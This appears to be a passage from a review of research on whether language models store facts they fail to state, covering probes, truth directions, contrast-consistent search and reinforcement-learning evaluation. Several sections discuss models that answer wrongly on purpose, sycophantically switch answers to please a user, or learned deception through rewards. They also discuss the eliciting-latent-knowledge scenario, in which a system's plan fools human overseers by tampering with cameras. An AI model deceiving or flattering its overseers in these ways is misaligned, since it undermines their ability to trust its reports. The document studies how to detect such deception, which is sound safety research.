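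One question asks which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus that shares the name B58 with a BMW engine. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" 0.012, and it never generated the reference answer, "Volvo Buses", in 1,000 attempts. P(True) gave "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" the same score of 0.98. The probe ranked both correct answers above the wrong ones, which gave it a perfect $K$ of 1, because $K$ depends only on the order of the answers and not on the margins between them. The probe's scores were 0.465 for "Volvo Buses", 0.080 for "Volvo" and 0.065 for "BMW Group", so it would have rejected every answer at the usual threshold of 0.5.

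A large gap in $K$ also doesn't mean that using the probe to choose answers will produce many more right ones. When the researchers picked the answer the probe scored highest among the 1,000 samples, average accuracy rose from 21.2%, for the model's most likely answer, to 23.7%. Accuracy would have reached 32.0% with the reference answer added to the list. Gemma, which had the largest relative gap in $K$, gained least, going from 22.7% to 23.7%, or to 27.6% with the reference answer included. Llama went from 22.1% to 25.4%, or to 34.5% with the reference answer included.

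### Could the probe have supplied the knowledge?

The probe learned from labelled answers, but it can't have memorised the facts it was tested on. Its 2,000 training questions shared no facts with the test, and a weighted sum of one hidden state can't learn who wrote a book that wasn't in its training data. The labels could still teach it something more general, such as what right answers tend to look like. Gekhman and colleagues partly guarded against this by taking the wrong answers in their training data from the model itself, so the probe couldn't simply learn to favour answers to which the model gave a high probability. They also trained only on questions that the model usually got right, so that the probe would learn to tell right answers from wrong ones rather than to spot questions that were hard for the model.

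The probe could have learned, in part, to recognise tidily written names. Every right answer in the training data matches the reference text exactly, while the wrong ones come from sampling at a high temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common. The reference answers that the researchers added by hand are also tidily written names. Tidiness can't explain why "Volvo Buses" scored higher than "BMW", but it could help reference answers score higher than clumsily written candidates. A classifier trained only on the text of the answers would measure the effect.

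Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, report that when models write out their own answers, the usual setting for probing studies, a classifier with ten features of the visible text matches or beats probes on hidden states. In their main experiment, they asked Qwen3 0.6B whether a conclusion followed from some premises. It said yes all 1,200 times, though half the conclusions were invalid. A probe on the hidden states separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.96. (AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen valid case scores higher than a randomly chosen invalid one, and is closely related to $K$.) But the difference between the model's own output scores for "yes" and "no" already gave an AUC of 0.89. This difference always favoured "yes", and subtracting a constant from it raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. In the 8B model, the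 probe's AUC was only 0.008 higher than that of the output scores.

A constant lean of that kind can't have produced the gap in *Inside-Out*, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the order of the answers, and so $K$, unchanged. The logic task also doesn't involve recall. But the experiment does show how much apparently hidden knowledge can disappear when the probe is compared with the model's output scores instead of its final answers. That is a reason for caution about multiple-choice comparisons like the one in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025), which reports that probes for the right option were consistently more accurate than the models' own choices.

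Some of what a probe detects may also not be specific to the model being probed. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict, from the question alone, whether a model would answer correctly. They compared probes on the model's own hidden states with probes on another model's, using Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. On full test sets, the model's own states gave little or no advantage. The models succeeded or failed together on about 80% of factual questions, so one model's states predicted another's results well. On only the questions where one model succeeded and the other failed, the model's own states were about 5% better for facts and no better for mathematics. This fits the idea that each model has its own store of facts, but the advantage is modest. The probes also predicted whether a model would succeed, which is different from picking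 the right answer from a list.

The external scores in *Inside-Out* also leave room for doubt. By the paper's definition, a model has hidden knowledge only if the internal score beats every possible external score, but the researchers tested only three, with prompts they had not tuned for performance. Another prompt might bring the external score up to the probe's level. The study can therefore show that the hidden states separate right answers from wrong ones better than three reasonable ways of asking, but not better than every way of asking.

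### Stored in one setting and missing in another

Calderon and colleagues look for better ways to ask models for facts. They don't examine a model's internals, so their method also works on closed models, and they define both storage and knowledge by what the model answers. Their 2,150 facts come from Wikipedia, which is very likely to be in any large model's training text.

Under the paper's definition, a model encodes a fact if it can complete the fact in a context close to the original. The model gets the opening of the Wikipedia article, typically about 100 words, up to the point where the answer would appear. It then either continues the sentence or answers a direct question about the missing item, and passing either task is enough. It answers eight times and passes if more than half of the answers that can be graded are right. To know the fact, the model has to pass on four questions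 asked without the article. Two ask for the item that came later in the text, in different wordings, and the other two give that item and ask for the earlier one. For the Boardwalk, the questions ask where Oasis first played and who first played there.

Across 13 models and more than 4 million answers, the strongest models, including Gemini 3 and GPT-5, encoded 95 to 98% of the facts. They failed to recall 25 to 33% of them without thinking (writing out reasoning before answering), and 11 or 12% with it.

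Part of this gap comes from the definitions, because one success out of two is easier to achieve than four out of four. GPT-5 passed the forward questions for 82.9% of the facts it encoded and the reversed questions for 74%, but it passed both for only about 65%. If only the forward questions counted, the share of encoded facts that GPT-5 can't recall would be about 17% instead of 35%.

However, the failures follow a pattern that looser definitions wouldn't produce. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of facts from the most visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 94.5% from the least visited fifth. Among the facts it had encoded, it directly recalled 84.6% of the popular ones and 63.3% of the obscure ones, so obscurity affects recall much more than storage. Rewording a question without changing its direction made no significant difference in any of 104 comparisons. Rewording, the simplest way to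 bring out a fact, may therefore help less than expected, at least for models that follow instructions and questions that are already clear.

Nearly all the models showed the reversal curse when they had to produce the answer, doing worse on reversed questions than on forward ones. When they chose from four options, reversed questions were easier than forward ones for nine models and about as hard for the other four. If training had stored the association in only one direction, the options shouldn't have helped so much more with reversed questions. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have the association both ways and fail to recall it. A model can sometimes answer a multiple-choice question without knowing the fact, by ruling out the other three options. But that is true of forward questions too, so it doesn't obviously explain why the gap closes.

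### What thinking recovers, and the open models

In models trained to reason before answering, thinking recovered 40 to 65% of the facts that the models had encoded but couldn't recall directly, and at most about 20% of the facts they had not encoded. The gain is odd because these questions need no chain of reasoning. The models also became more consistently right over their eight answers, so the gain can't come only from more varied answers giving more chances to hit the right one. Calderon and colleagues think that the reasoning text brings up related details, such as the band's early days in Manchester, which then help to retrieve the answer. Thinking helped most with obscure facts and reversed questions, where direct recall was weakest.

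The study's open-weight evidence comes only from Google's Gemma 3 family, in four sizes. The figures are percentages of all the facts the researchers could grade.

| Gemma 3 | Encoded | Recalled directly | Recalled only with thinking | Encoded but never recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 14.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 |
| 4B | 42.9 | 10.4 | 3.6 | 28.9 |
| 12B | 63.8 | 23.6 | 7.4 | 32.8 |
| 27B | 76.4 | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 |

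Calderon and colleagues read this as evidence that a bigger model stores more but doesn't necessarily retrieve it any better. The facts that a model stored but couldn't recall directly leveled off at about 40% of the total for both the 12B and the 27B model. However, the share of stored facts that a model could recall directly rose steadily with size, from 6% at 1B to 24%, 37% and finally 47%. Retrieval therefore improved with size, but not fast enough to reduce the number of stored facts that went unrecalled.

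Thinking helped Gemma 3 little, recovering only about a fifth of the facts that the 27B model stored but didn't recall directly. Gemma 3 had no special training in reasoning, so the researchers prompted it to reason step by step. It then more often gave at least one right answer in eight tries, but the 4B, 12B and 27B models were less consistently right, which looks like more varied guessing. The strong results for thinking come from closed models, whose developers don't publish their sizes.

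The weak point in this definition of storage is that the article's opening, included to recreate the conditions of training, also gives the model information. One passage introduces the Scottish band Love and Money, names three of its founders and the group they came from, and stops just before the name of the bassist. A model that supplies "Bobby Paterson" must have seen the name somewhere, though the three other names narrow the possibilities a good deal. The researchers used a language model to screen out facts that a reader could guess from the passage, which probably removed most of the easy cases but not all. A model that fails the test may still have stored the fact, since a different passage might have prompted the model to state it.

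Calderon and colleagues suggest that what Gekhman and colleagues found may be the same phenomenon. A model might state a fact that seems detectable only in its hidden states if the prompt were closer to the text where it learned the fact. This is plausible, but the two studies used different facts and different models. A direct test would take the questions that Llama, Mistral and Gemma never got right in 1,000 attempts, put the matching Wikipedia text before each one, and count how many the same models then answered. If they answered most of them, the probe would have found knowledge that a good prompt could also elicit, but if they answered few, there would be a stronger case that some knowledge is detectable only in the hidden states.

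### Supplying the first piece of the answer

The first token of the right answer is a much smaller hint than a Wikipedia passage. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, start the model's reply with that token and let the model continue. The idea comes from research on people who can't quite recall a word but often can when they hear its first sound. The team tested 16 open-weight models, from 270 million to 72 billion parameters, on three sets of English trivia and search questions. They excluded one-token answers from the main results, because the hint would be the whole answer.

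| | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 12,253 | 12,253 |
| Wrong without the hint | 4,628 | 3,058 |
| Wrong answers that the hint corrected | 46.3% | 46.7% |
| Right answers that the hint spoiled | 5.5% | 4.2% |

The 70B model made a third fewer mistakes, but the hint corrected almost the same share of them. That share was between 40 and 50% for all but the three weakest of the 16 models. A random first token lowered accuracy in every model. In checks on the Llama models, a plausible but wrong first token also lowered accuracy, and a stock phrase introducing the answer made no real difference.

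Sok and colleagues acknowledge that the hint, the first token of the answer, may give the answer away. Anyone who hears that the host city of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P" can guess Paris. They therefore separated mistakes by whether the right first token was among the model's likely ones, which together made up 95% of the probability. For the 8B model, the right token was outside that group in 57% of mistakes. The hint still corrected 40.4% of these, whereas trying each of the model's likely first tokens and using the answer key to pick the best result would have corrected 24.8%. For the 70B model, the figures were 44.6% with the hint and 22.6% with the model's own tokens. The hint therefore leads to correct answers that the model's likely first tokens don't. It also supplies at least 4.3 bits of information in these cases, because a token outside the likely group has a probability of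 at most 5%.

In a further check without hints, the researchers had the models reason through each question 16 times and counted a mistake as recoverable if any attempt was right. For the 8B model, 77% of the mistakes that the first token corrected were recoverable this way, compared with 59% of all mistakes. For the 70B model, the figures were 62% and 47%. The two methods therefore tend to correct mistakes on the same questions. Sok and colleagues treat even one success in 16 attempts as a sign that the model has encoded the fact, and they attribute this criterion to Calderon and colleagues. But Calderon and colleagues require a majority of answers to be right, and they test without reasoning because a model can reason its way to a fact it never stored.

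In the strongest control, the researchers paired questions that have the same type of answer, such as a place. They gave the model each question with its own right opening and with its partner's, which is wrong for it, and matched the two openings so that the model gave them about equal probability beforehand. Both openings made the models change their answers about equally often. But Llama 3.1 8B was more confident in its continuation of the right opening for 66.7% of 2,332 questions, and the 70B model for 65.0% of 1,485, against 50% by chance. Confidence means that the model spread its probability over fewer possible next tokens. Since the openings were closely matched in type and likelihood, the model must hold some further link between the question and the right answer, though not necessarily the fact itself. For example, a question about a Spanish singer might make a Spanish surname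 easier to complete, even if the model has nothing stored about that singer.

The model also can't easily use this preference by itself. Sok and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B complete an answer from each of 36 possible first characters and then choose one. For two-thirds of the questions, at least one completion was correct. But the model usually continued its own wrong opening more confidently than the right one, and the search helped only about as much as beam search, a standard method that tracks several likely outputs at once. The researchers suggest getting the opening from outside the model, for example by searching documents, but the documents would then supply part of the answer.

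## Do a model's internal states record what is true when its answers are wrong?

Gekhman, Calderon, Sok and their colleagues all knew the correct answers when they looked for stored facts. A researcher who knows the correct answer can check whether a probe ranks it first, or whether giving the model the answer's first token helps it produce the rest. Neither check is possible when nobody outside the model can tell whether its answer is right, which is also when whatever the model has stored would be most useful.

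### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, gave this problem its name and its standard example. In the example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. Its predictor takes the view from a camera in the vault and a planned sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system runs many plans through the predictor, people judge the predicted videos, and the system carries out a plan whose video looks good.

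Many of the plans are too complicated for people to follow. Some might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the predicted video would still show a diamond on its pedestal. But to predict that video correctly, the predictor has to account for the swap or the tampering. Its computation therefore contains the information that would change people's judgement, and the difficulty is extracting it.

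Christiano and colleagues imagine adding a reporter, a second output that draws on the predictor's computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" Developers could train the reporter on simple scenes, where people are sure of the answers, and hope that it stays honest on complicated ones. But two different kinds of reporter would pass this training. A "direct translator" converts what the predictor has computed about the room into an answer. A "human simulator" answers with what a person watching the video would believe. People are right about the simple scenes, so the two reporters give the same answers and the training data can't favour the translator. If people label a few scenes wrongly, the data favour the simulator, because it copies the mistakes.

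When the tampering is invisible to people, the translator answers no and the simulator answers yes. More cameras would help, but Christiano and colleagues don't want to rely on them, since a clever enough plan could fool those too. They also reject any training method if they can think of one plausible case where it fails. Experiments on language models usually test only whether the hidden states of existing models contain something that tracks the truth when the output doesn't. The human simulator is a concern in these experiments too, because representing both what is true and what people tend to believe would help a model predict human writing.

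### Searching without labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) used no human labels in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

For each yes-or-no question, the software writes two texts, one ending in "Yes" and one ending in "No", and records the model's hidden state at the last token of each. The two states differ for a dull reason, the last word, and perhaps for an interesting one, since one text is true and the other false. To remove the dull difference, the method subtracts the average of all the "Yes" states from each "Yes" state, and does the same for "No". A linear probe then turns each state into a number between 0 and 1, written $p^+$ for the "Yes" text and $p^-$ for the "No" text. Training adjusts the probe to make this loss as small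 as possible, averaged over all the questions:

$$L = \left[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\right]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2 .$$

The first term is the consistency loss, which is zero when the two numbers add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by outputting 0.5 every time. The second term, the confidence loss, prevents this because it is small only when one of the two numbers is close to zero.

Suppose the question is "Are cats mammals?" Here is the loss for four pairs of probabilities, invented for illustration:

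| "Cats are mammals: Yes" | "Cats are mammals: No" | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

The probe's answer is the average of $p^+$ and $1-p^-$, which is 0.85 (yes) in the first row and 0.15 (no) in the last. The last row is wrong about cats but has the same loss as the first. CCS can therefore sort statements into two groups, but its loss doesn't show which group is true. Burns and colleagues scored both ways of labeling the groups against the correct answers and kept the better one, so their test used a little supervision.

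"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" tested contrast-consistent search (CCS), a probe trained without labels, on ten datasets and six models. Averaged over five of the models (the sixth had trained on most of the test data), CCS was right 71.2% of the time. The models' direct answers, corrected for any constant lean towards one answer, were right 67.2% of the time, and a probe trained with labels was right 83.7% of the time. Only one of the six, the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, is a decoder-only model like Llama. On GPT-J, the direct answers were right 56.0% of the time and CCS 61.7%, compared with 50% for guessing.

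Another test in the paper put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt to mislead the models into giving more wrong answers. This hardly affected most of the models, but the accuracy of UnifiedQA's answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on its hidden states went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The hidden states seem to have kept knowledge that the answers no longer reflected. However, according to a footnote, correctly answered questions had a similar effect, so the unusual prefix may have confused UnifiedQA without leading it to imitate mistakes.

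### The most prominent feature

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that a probe can minimize the CCS loss without tracking truth. It can instead track any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether the question has an even number of words. The probe outputs 1 for "Yes" and 0 for "No" when the question has the property, and the reverse when it doesn't. The two outputs always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so the loss is zero, its minimum. The proof shows only that such a probe exists. The probe may not be linear, and training may not find it.

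*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* tested probes trained with contrast-consistent search (CCS), mainly on Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. The task was to tell favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones, with either "Banana" or "Shed" added at random to the end of each prompt. The probes' accuracy on the reviews dropped to 50%. Many of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting weights, had learned to sort "Banana" from "Shed" with 100% accuracy. In a more natural version, the prompt included the randomly chosen opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes predicted her opinion. In a third, the prompt explained that Alice always answers wrongly about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes then gave the wrong answer about companies but did well on other topics.

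These results don't establish that the probes had found the model's representation of Alice's opinion. Farquhar and colleagues concede that when the prompt states her opinion outright, a probe may only be detecting whether two mentions of "positive" or "negative" match. In either case, the probe isn't tracking the sentiment of the review. Farquhar and colleagues also found that CCS mostly agrees with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which the hidden states vary most and ignores logical consistency. In the original experiments by Burns and colleagues, PCA scored 70.1% and CCS 71.2%. Most of CCS's performance seems to come from the pairs of contrasting texts, and rather little from the consistency loss.

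Burns argued that only a few features in a model behave like truth, so a researcher could list them and pick out the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues think there are many, because a model that predicts text from the internet benefits from tracking what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe, and each of those sets of beliefs is about as consistent as the truth. Neither side has counted these features. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) groups the contrast pairs by their prominent features and normalises each group separately, to remove the cruder distractions. This removes "Banana" and "Shed" in the same way as "Yes" and "No". But it is hard to see how it could separate a model's own view from that of a character it is simulating, which is the separation that matters in the vault example.

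### Truth directions

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) again used labelled statements, to ask whether a model represents truth in the same way across subjects. They gave the Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters simple true statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The Spanish word 'carne' means 'meat'", and false versions of them.

To choose which hidden state to probe, they asked a model whether "The city of Chicago is in Canada" is true, then ran it again and replaced one hidden state at a time with the matching state from a prompt about Toronto. Swapping the states at the end of the sentence and at its full stop pushed the answer from false towards true. The probes therefore read the hidden state at the full stop, taken from layer 15 in the 13B model.

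Fitting the probe takes no more than averaging. If $\mu^+$ is the average hidden state of the true statements and $\mu^-$ that of the false ones, the truth direction is

$$\theta = \mu^+ - \mu^- .$$

Suppose hidden states had only two numbers, and the averages were (3, 1) for true statements and (1, 1) for false ones. Then $\theta$ is (2, 0), so the second number doesn't affect the score. A new statement at (2.5, 4) is 0.5 above the midpoint on the first number, so its score is 2 × 0.5 = 1, and the probe classes it as true because the score is positive. Logistic regression, the more common method, instead adjusts the direction to separate the labelled examples as well as possible, which can tilt the direction away from the feature itself.

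In the 7B model, statements comparing numbers clustered by surface details, such as whether the word "eighty" appeared. In the 13B model, true statements separated from false ones, but in opposite directions for "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y". In the 70B model, the direction was the same for both. In the 13B and 70B models, probes trained on both kinds of comparison classified the Spanish translations as true or false with over 95% accuracy.

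Surface wording can't explain that last result. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) trained classifiers on the words of the same statements, with no access to a model. When trained on number comparisons and tested on Spanish, the word classifier scored 0.49, about chance, while the published probes scored 0.97 in both models. The probes did much worse when trained only on "larger than" and tested on "smaller than". The word classifier scored 0.00 on this transfer, presumably because the openings that make a "larger than" statement true make a "smaller than" statement false. The 13B probe scored 0.07, so it was following much the same rule. The 70B probe scored 0.55, so even in that model a direction learned from "larger than" alone was no use for "smaller than".

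Marks and Tegmark also checked whether the direction only marks likely text. After "The city of Paris is not in", the 70B model gives "France" the highest probability of any country, which makes the sentence false. Probes trained to tell likely from unlikely text did worse than chance on such sentences. The study couldn't separate truth from common belief, because all its statements were uncontroversial. A direction for "what most people would accept" would pass all these tests, as would the human simulator.

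They then steered the models by adding $\theta$ to the hidden states of a false statement, or subtracting it from those of a true one, and measured how far the model's verdict of TRUE or FALSE moved. A score of 0 means no change, and a score of 1 means that the model labels the false statement true as confidently as it does a true one, or the reverse. The test statements were always the Spanish translations.

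| Direction fitted on | Method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and their negations | averages | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Cities and their negations | logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Larger and smaller numbers | averages | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| Likely and unlikely text | averages | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

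A direction learned from statements about cities can almost reverse the model's verdict on a statement about a Spanish word, which is good evidence that the model uses something along that direction when it judges statements. The two methods classified the Spanish statements about equally well, yet one steered the 13B model far better than the other, so a probe's accuracy is a poor guide to whether its direction matters to the model. A direction fitted on text with no truth value (last row) also moved the verdicts a good deal, perhaps because the true Spanish statements are also the likely ones (the correlation is 0.95). Some of the steering effect may therefore come from likelihood.

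A model trained only to predict text might develop such a direction because true statements tend to appear near other true ones. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) trained a one-layer transformer on data with this pattern. The model memorised individual facts within a few training steps. Much later it learned to separate true statements from false ones, which helped it predict what came next.

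### Models trained to answer wrongly

Marks and Tegmark gave their models statements to read, so the models weren't producing falsehoods of their own. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023), Mallen, Brumley and colleagues trained models to give wrong answers in certain contexts. They fine-tuned eight models of 410 million to 12 billion parameters, including Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, on each of twelve tasks, making 96 "quirky" models. A quirky model answers correctly when the prompt mentions Alice and follows a plausible wrong rule when it mentions Bob. For example, Bob's rule for addition accepts a result if it equals the true sum with its first digit raised by one. His rule for reviews calls a review positive if it contains any word from a list of 2,000 positive words.

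The researchers fitted probes on Alice's prompts and applied them to Bob's. On Alice's prompts, the right answer is always the same as the answer the model is about to output, so a probe fitted on them may learn to read either one. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) calls this confusion "aliasing". In the middle layers, the probes usually gave the right answer for Bob's prompts too, but in later layers they sometimes gave Bob's answer instead.

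The paper scores probes on a scale where 0 means no better than a probe trained on Bob's answers, and 1 means as good as a probe trained on Alice's answers in Alice's own prompts. The best method recovered 89% of the gap between the two. In a harder test, the probes were trained only on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested on the hardest quarter of Bob's. This is closer to the vault, where people can label only the simple scenes. The best method recovered 75% of the gap in this test, with an average AUC of 0.79 between a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87.

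The addition result is less surprising than it sounds. A model has to work out the true sum before it can raise the first digit, so its hidden states almost certainly contain that sum. But Bob's rule for reviews doesn't require working out the true answer first, and the same method recovered 92% of the gap there, compared with 81% for addition. It did much worse on science questions (40%) and subtraction (49%). Within the range tested, it recovered a larger share of the gap when the underlying model was more capable.

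CCS did relatively badly here. It rarely followed Bob, which supports the idea behind it, but it recovered only 54% of the gap on the hard test. The figure was 15% when it trained on all of Alice's and Bob's examples, although its supposed advantage was that it could use data nobody can label. Probes in general were also sensitive to phrasing. For Mistral 7B, varying the wording of the prompts cut the average recovery from 63% to 41%.

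The quirks were a small change to models that had already learned the right answers. A model that picked up its errors during pre-training might have different internal states. Some kinds of training can also make probes unreliable, as *The Truth Was Never Gone* notes of models that learned deception through rewards.

### New subjects, negations and larger models

Most of these probes read a single layer, and their results depend heavily on which one. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B and three other models of similar or smaller size. On statements like "The city of Paris is in France", a probe was nearly perfect from layer 4 onwards. On negated statements like "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the same probe had an AUC of about 0 from layer 4 to layer 10, so it marked nearly every true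 statement as false and vice versa. It began to get the negations right in the middle layers.

Poulis and colleagues split the truth signal into a part that flips when a statement contains "not" and a part that doesn't. At layer 7 the flipping part accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth and the steady part for 10%. The two were equal at layer 12, and the steady part was larger after that. Earlier researchers reported that truth occupies two dimensions, but they had chosen layer 12, so their result now seems to describe the model only halfway through its computation. The change across layers also suggests that some of the failures on negation in older studies came from probing too early.

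Other failures remain in deeper layers. The directions worked for recalled facts but generalised much less well to statements that take several steps to judge, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany" followed by a list of five, or arithmetic with two or three operations. Telling the model to assess whether the statement is correct changed the directions considerably and could improve transfer between factual tasks.

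*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) reports the main test on a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers collected true and false statements of five kinds: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. A probe trained on any one kind scored an AUC above 0.95 on that kind and carried over well to the other four. They then tried the probes on sycophantic lying. They asked the model science questions, then asked again with a made-up user who claimed expertise and stated an answer. If the model switched to the user's answer, they counted the new answer as a lie. The probes scored about 0.55 on this test, close to guessing.

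That label may be wrong. A mathematician's opinion is evidence about a mathematical question, so a model that switches may now be treating the new answer as correct, in which case there is no lie for the probe to detect. Ying and colleagues treat the first answer as the model's true belief, but their data can't rule out that the belief changed. Post-training does seem to play a part, since probes trained on the general statements scored 0.74 on sycophancy in both the 70B and 8B base models, but 0.62 in the 70B chat version and 0.59 in the 8B chat version.

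A single probe trained on all the kinds of data together did well on every one, including sycophancy. Ying and colleagues conclude that models have a range of truth directions, from very general to very narrow, and that a probe trained on one subject picks up a mixture of them. That fits the conflicting results of earlier studies. The joint probe's success is weaker evidence that such a probe would find unknown falsehoods, because it was trained on labelled examples of sycophantic lying, and Ying and colleagues warn that it could still miss a new type of deception. They also cite a 2024 finding by Junteng Liu and colleagues that probes trained on one dataset lose about 25% of their accuracy on others, and that training on more than 40 datasets prevents most of this loss.

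The evidence on whether size alone matters is mixed. Llama 2's directions became more general from 7B to 70B, but the pattern of success and failure that Ying and colleagues found in the 70B model was similar in Llama 3.1 8B.

### When a probe beats the model's own answer

*Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) examined disagreements between probes and answers in two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J. Probes were more accurate on all three of its datasets, by less than a point on search questions for GPT-J (62.5% against 61.8%) and by 20 points on a set of factual claims (71.0% against 50.4%). Some researchers have read this kind of gap as lying, but on two of the three datasets it was rare for the probe to be confidently right while the model was confidently wrong. More often one of them was unsure, and the probe's confidence matched its accuracy better. When GPT2-XL was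 fine-tuned on right answers and then asked directly, it beat the probe by 6.9 and 4.0 points on two datasets and lost by 1.7 on the third, so a good part of the probe's lead had come from its labelled examples.

The same question applies to the October 2026 study in which Choo and colleagues read tool requirements from hidden states. Each query had three yes-or-no labels: whether answering it needs outside information, whether it needs processing such as arithmetic, and whether it changes something in the world, such as making a booking. A classification counted as correct only if all three labels were right. The percentages below are for 920 test queries. Researchers showed each model four worked examples before asking it for the labels. The text-only column gives the best result from three classifiers that had no access to the models' hidden states.

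| Model | Asked in words | Text-only classifier | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.0 | 86.0 | 94.0 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 59.7 | 86.0 | 92.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 69.5 | 86.0 | 94.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 54.4 | 86.0 | 92.5 |

The probes beat the models' own answers by 25 to 38 points. But a classifier that counts words and word fragments, trained on the same 1,600 queries, beat those answers by 17 to 32 points. The labels and the query text are therefore enough to close most of the gap. The labels also follow conventions that four examples may not convey. For instance, "Find a hotel" counts as only looking, even if the user means to book one.

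On 220 queries written to mislead, such as one about a report titled "Current Stock" that already contains the figure it asks for, probes on the hidden states got 58 to 62% fully right, compared with 39% for the best text-only classifier. So the hidden states reflect the meaning of a request better than its wording does, although the misleading queries still lowered the probes' scores by over 30 points. Choo and colleagues didn't test whether the models use this information when they choose a tool. All four models have 7 to 9 billion parameters.

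### Does the model use what a probe finds?

A probe can read a property from a model's internal states even if that property plays no part in the model's behaviour. Similarly, a viewer can work out the time of day from the shadows in a photograph even if the photographer never thought about it.

Control tasks test how much of the result comes from the probe. Researchers train the same kind of probe on meaningless labels, such as ones assigned by coin toss. If it learns these nearly as well as it learns the truth, its success is little evidence about the model. The word classifiers in *How High Is 0.6?* serve a similar purpose by measuring how much can be predicted from the text alone. Mallen and colleagues drew ten million probes with random weights, using labels only to choose which end of each direction meant "true". Directions that separated right from wrong answers reasonably well were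 fairly common, so a decent score for one probe isn't much evidence of a dedicated truth feature.

None of these controls shows that the model uses the information. To test that, researchers have to change the hidden states and see whether the behaviour changes, as Marks and Tegmark did. However, their models were judging statements that somebody else had written, not stating facts themselves. Ying and colleagues tested steering on factual questions in Llama 8B. They took 1,024 questions, paired each right answer with a wrong one of the same type, such as another person's name, and measured how steering changed the model's preference between the two. Directions specific to one subject raised the odds of the right answer by about 5% on average, while the general direction, which worked as a detector everywhere, lowered them by about 7%. Ying and colleagues suggest that a general direction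 may be a blend of the narrow ones, useful for monitoring a model but not part of how it produces answers.

The steering helped most on questions where the model already strongly preferred the right answer. It had minimal effect on questions where the model initially favoured the wrong answer, which is where latent knowledge would be useful.

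## Do models already know how to reason before they are trained to?

Many recent models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, checking steps and starting again when something looks wrong. Developers usually train this behaviour by reinforcement learning (RL) with verifiable rewards. The model makes several attempts at a problem, a program checks each final answer, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The program never shows the model a worked solution, so training can reinforce only methods that the model itself produced. The base model may therefore already have been able to reason this way but done so too rarely for an ordinary test to show it.

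### One success in many attempts

If training raises a model's accuracy from 20% to 40%, the model may have learned to solve problems it couldn't solve before, or it may now reliably solve problems it used to solve only occasionally. Accuracy alone can't distinguish these cases, but pass@k, the share of problems solved by at least one of k sampled answers, helps to do so.

Suppose a base model solves a problem in 2% of its samples. A single attempt will almost certainly fail, but a run of 64 attempts contains at least one success $1 - 0.98^{64}$ of the time, or about 73%, and a run of 256 does so more than 99% of the time. If training raises the success rate to 50%, pass@1 jumps from 2% to 50% while pass@256 barely changes, because the problem was already within reach. If the base model never solved the problem, pass@256 starts at zero, and a rise suggests that training added something. Researchers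 use the term capability boundary for the set of problems that a model can solve at some large k. To estimate pass@k for one problem, they usually draw n samples, count the c correct ones, and work out the chance that k samples picked at random from the n include a correct one:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}.$$

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models of 7B to 32B parameters before and after RL, on mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. The RL-trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and then overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva quantitative problems, a 32B base model solved about 9 percentage points more than its RL-trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem. In the researchers'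 own training run, the share of training problems solved in one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

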